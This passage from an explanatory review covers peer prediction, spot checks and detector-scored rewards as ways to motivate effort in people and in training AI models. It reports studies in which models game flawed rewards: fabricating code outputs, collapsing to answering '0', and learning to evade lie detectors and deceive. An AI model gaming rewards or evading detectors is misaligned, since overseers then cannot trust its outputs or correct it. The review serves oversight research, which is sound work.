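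The paper's theorems concern mechanisms that work without advance knowledge of how students' observations are related. Such a mechanism receives only the grades, which don't show whether students judged quality or length. If the two observations have the same statistical pattern across students, grading by length earns the same reward as careful reading without the effort, so every student prefers the outcome in which nobody reads. Every such mechanism has settings where this happens. Some earlier mechanisms were proven to reward everyone at least as well in the honest outcome as in any other, but those proofs assumed that each student observes only one thing about each essay.

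The remedy is to have a teaching assistant grade some essays. With probability *p*, a student's reward depends on how well she agrees with the assistant. Otherwise, she could receive a peer-prediction reward or a constant one. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a condition met by every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of, the constant reward needs no more spot checks than peer prediction and gives a stronger guarantee.

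An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose careful reading takes effort worth 3 points to a student and earns her 30 points more than grading by length when the essay is checked. If the reward for unchecked essays is constant, reading is worthwhile when *p*, the chance of a check, exceeds 10%, whatever her classmates do. With peer prediction, suppose each student earns 10 points per unchecked essay if everyone grades by length and 6 if everyone reads, while a student who reads alone earns nothing. The class as a whole is then better off reading only if *p* exceeds about 21%, and a student would start reading on her own only if it exceeds about 33%. These thresholds are higher because the spot checks have to outweigh both the effort of reading and the reward for agreeing with classmates who grade by length.

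This argument doesn't show that people will settle on the lazy outcome. The paper cites experiments in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues' preferred scheme has some practical support, since a similar system worked well in a large class over three years.

### The spot check equivalence reply

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that peer prediction can be a good substitute for checking. They define a mechanism's spot check equivalence as the share of tasks an overseer would have to check against the truth to motivate effort as well as the mechanism does. A value of zero means the mechanism is no better than paying at random, and a value of one means it is as good as checking every task.

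In the main simulation, 50 workers each label 50 of 500 items, so five workers label each item. Workers who make a full effort choose the correct label out of four 67% to 87% of the time, depending on the item. Those who make no effort choose at random. Pay depends on how many other workers a person outscores. When everyone makes 60% of full effort, scoring raw agreement motivates workers better than checking 60% of the items does. Correlated agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, motivates them slightly less than checking 50% does.

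These values drop sharply when the overseer wants to sustain only a low level of effort. Each worker's score then depends on noisy answers from peers, so extra effort changes it little. Peer prediction is therefore much more useful in a crowd that is already working hard than for getting a lazy crowd started.

Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions in Gao and colleagues' paper. It adds up rewards task by task, while tournaments can motivate people more cheaply. It fixes the size of the rewards, although an overseer who can raise them needs fewer checks. It also assumes that workers who make no effort all see the same thing and can agree perfectly. The condition in the paper's main theorem amounts to assuming that peer prediction has a spot check equivalence of zero, so Xu and colleagues are not surprised that peer prediction doesn't help under that condition.

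They nevertheless concede that easily obtained shared information is common and that the objection could be strong. People who rate chatbot answers, for example, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true. The simulated shirkers answer independently at random, so the simulation leaves out the agreement that worries Gao and colleagues. The favorable results probably apply when shirkers guess separately, but much less when they copy from the same model, which chatbots make easy.

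### Training AI models on detector scores

Developers can also use a detector's scores as a reward in training. In a common method, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens when the rewards contain random errors. If a response earns a reward whenever the detector doesn't flag it, their equation for the low-effort share *p* is

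rate of change of *p* = −η × (TPR − FPR) × *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The direction of training depends only on TPR − FPR, the same difference that determines whether a penalty deters a worker. If it is positive, low effort declines toward zero. If it is negative, low effort takes over. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to write Python programs, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of this difference.

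Prevalence affects the speed. For the running example's detector, the equation gives:

| Low-effort share of responses | False share of flags | Speed compared with a perfect detector | Speed if the detector never raised false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 19% | 84% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 38% | 43% |

False flags do most harm when low effort is rare. In groups of eight responses at 1% prevalence, 92% of groups contain no low-effort response, but the detector flags at least one response in 57% of those groups. Training then favors some genuine responses over others because of false flags. If the errors are random, their effects on training cancel out on average, but the noise they add obscures the signal from the few low-effort responses.

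When low effort is pervasive, nearly all flags are correct, and the problem is that low-effort responses still earn rewards. At 90% prevalence, 75% of the rewarded responses are low-effort. Training still moves in the right direction, because a genuine response earns a reward 90% of the time and a low-effort one only 30%. But 43% of groups of eight responses contain no genuine response to reinforce. A model that never makes an effort can't learn to do so from these rewards alone.

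Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow training without changing where it ends up, but developers have limited time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and includes results from these programming experiments. With a difference of 0.3 between the two rates, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were correct programs being rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong programs being accepted, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct.

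### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed rewards. When the reward wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model dropped the format and then learned almost normally. When the reward accepted any answer containing "Certainly", progress stalled at a lower level. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with made-up outputs, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

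A detector that often flags terse but genuine responses would probably make a model wordy, as it might a human worker. If a detector misses low-effort responses that have a particular feature, the model could learn to add that feature and stop making an effort. Egashira and colleagues found that a low error rate at the start of training doesn't rule this out, because the model can learn to produce the kind of response that the reward scores wrongly.

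Experiments with lie detectors suggest that how often models deceive depends on both the detector's true positive rate and the training method. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers to most questions when it caught less than about 70% of lies. Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deceived far less.

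### Peer prediction as a reward

In the experiment described earlier, Qiu and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model with scores from a 135-million-parameter one, and the larger model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost through training on deceptive answers. They used 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that had a high peer-prediction score and one that had a low score. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 on 85 subjects. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model recovered less of the lost accuracy.

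This is good evidence that a weak model's peer-prediction scores can help repair a dishonest model. It is weaker evidence about low effort, because the bad answers were deceptive rather than lazy. The model also trained on pairs fixed in advance, so it could not try new answers and discover which ones fooled the scoring. The scores' correlation with accuracy varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

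The number of deceptive participants can also change whether honesty or deception earns the higher score. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, deceptive participants scored below honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but above them when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter scoring model still favored honesty with two deceptive participants and gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is the equilibrium with the highest reward, but they assume that each participant has a single private answer and that effort doesn't reduce the reward. Gao and colleagues' objection applies when participants can instead all use the same low-effort shortcut.

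Training has already produced something close to a no-effort equilibrium. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same question. Eventually it answered "0" both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about a spinning wheel, and every "0" earned the full reward. Its written reasoning contained the correct results, but it discarded them.

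*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once a wrong answer is the most common one, the reward makes it even more common. Wrong majorities are also more frequent on harder questions, where an overseer most needs a substitute for checking. Correlated agreement would give no credit for answering "0" to everything, but it would still reward copies of a model that all gave the same wrong answer to a question, as long as that answer varied between questions.

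A detector that is good enough at the start of training may not stay good enough. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If it also rejected 10% of correct answers from each model, the difference between its rejection rates for wrong and correct answers, which drives training, would shrink from 0.58 to 0.07. Developers can watch for this by checking a random sample of responses during training, since a rising average reward could mean that the model is making more effort or that the detector is missing more of its shirking.
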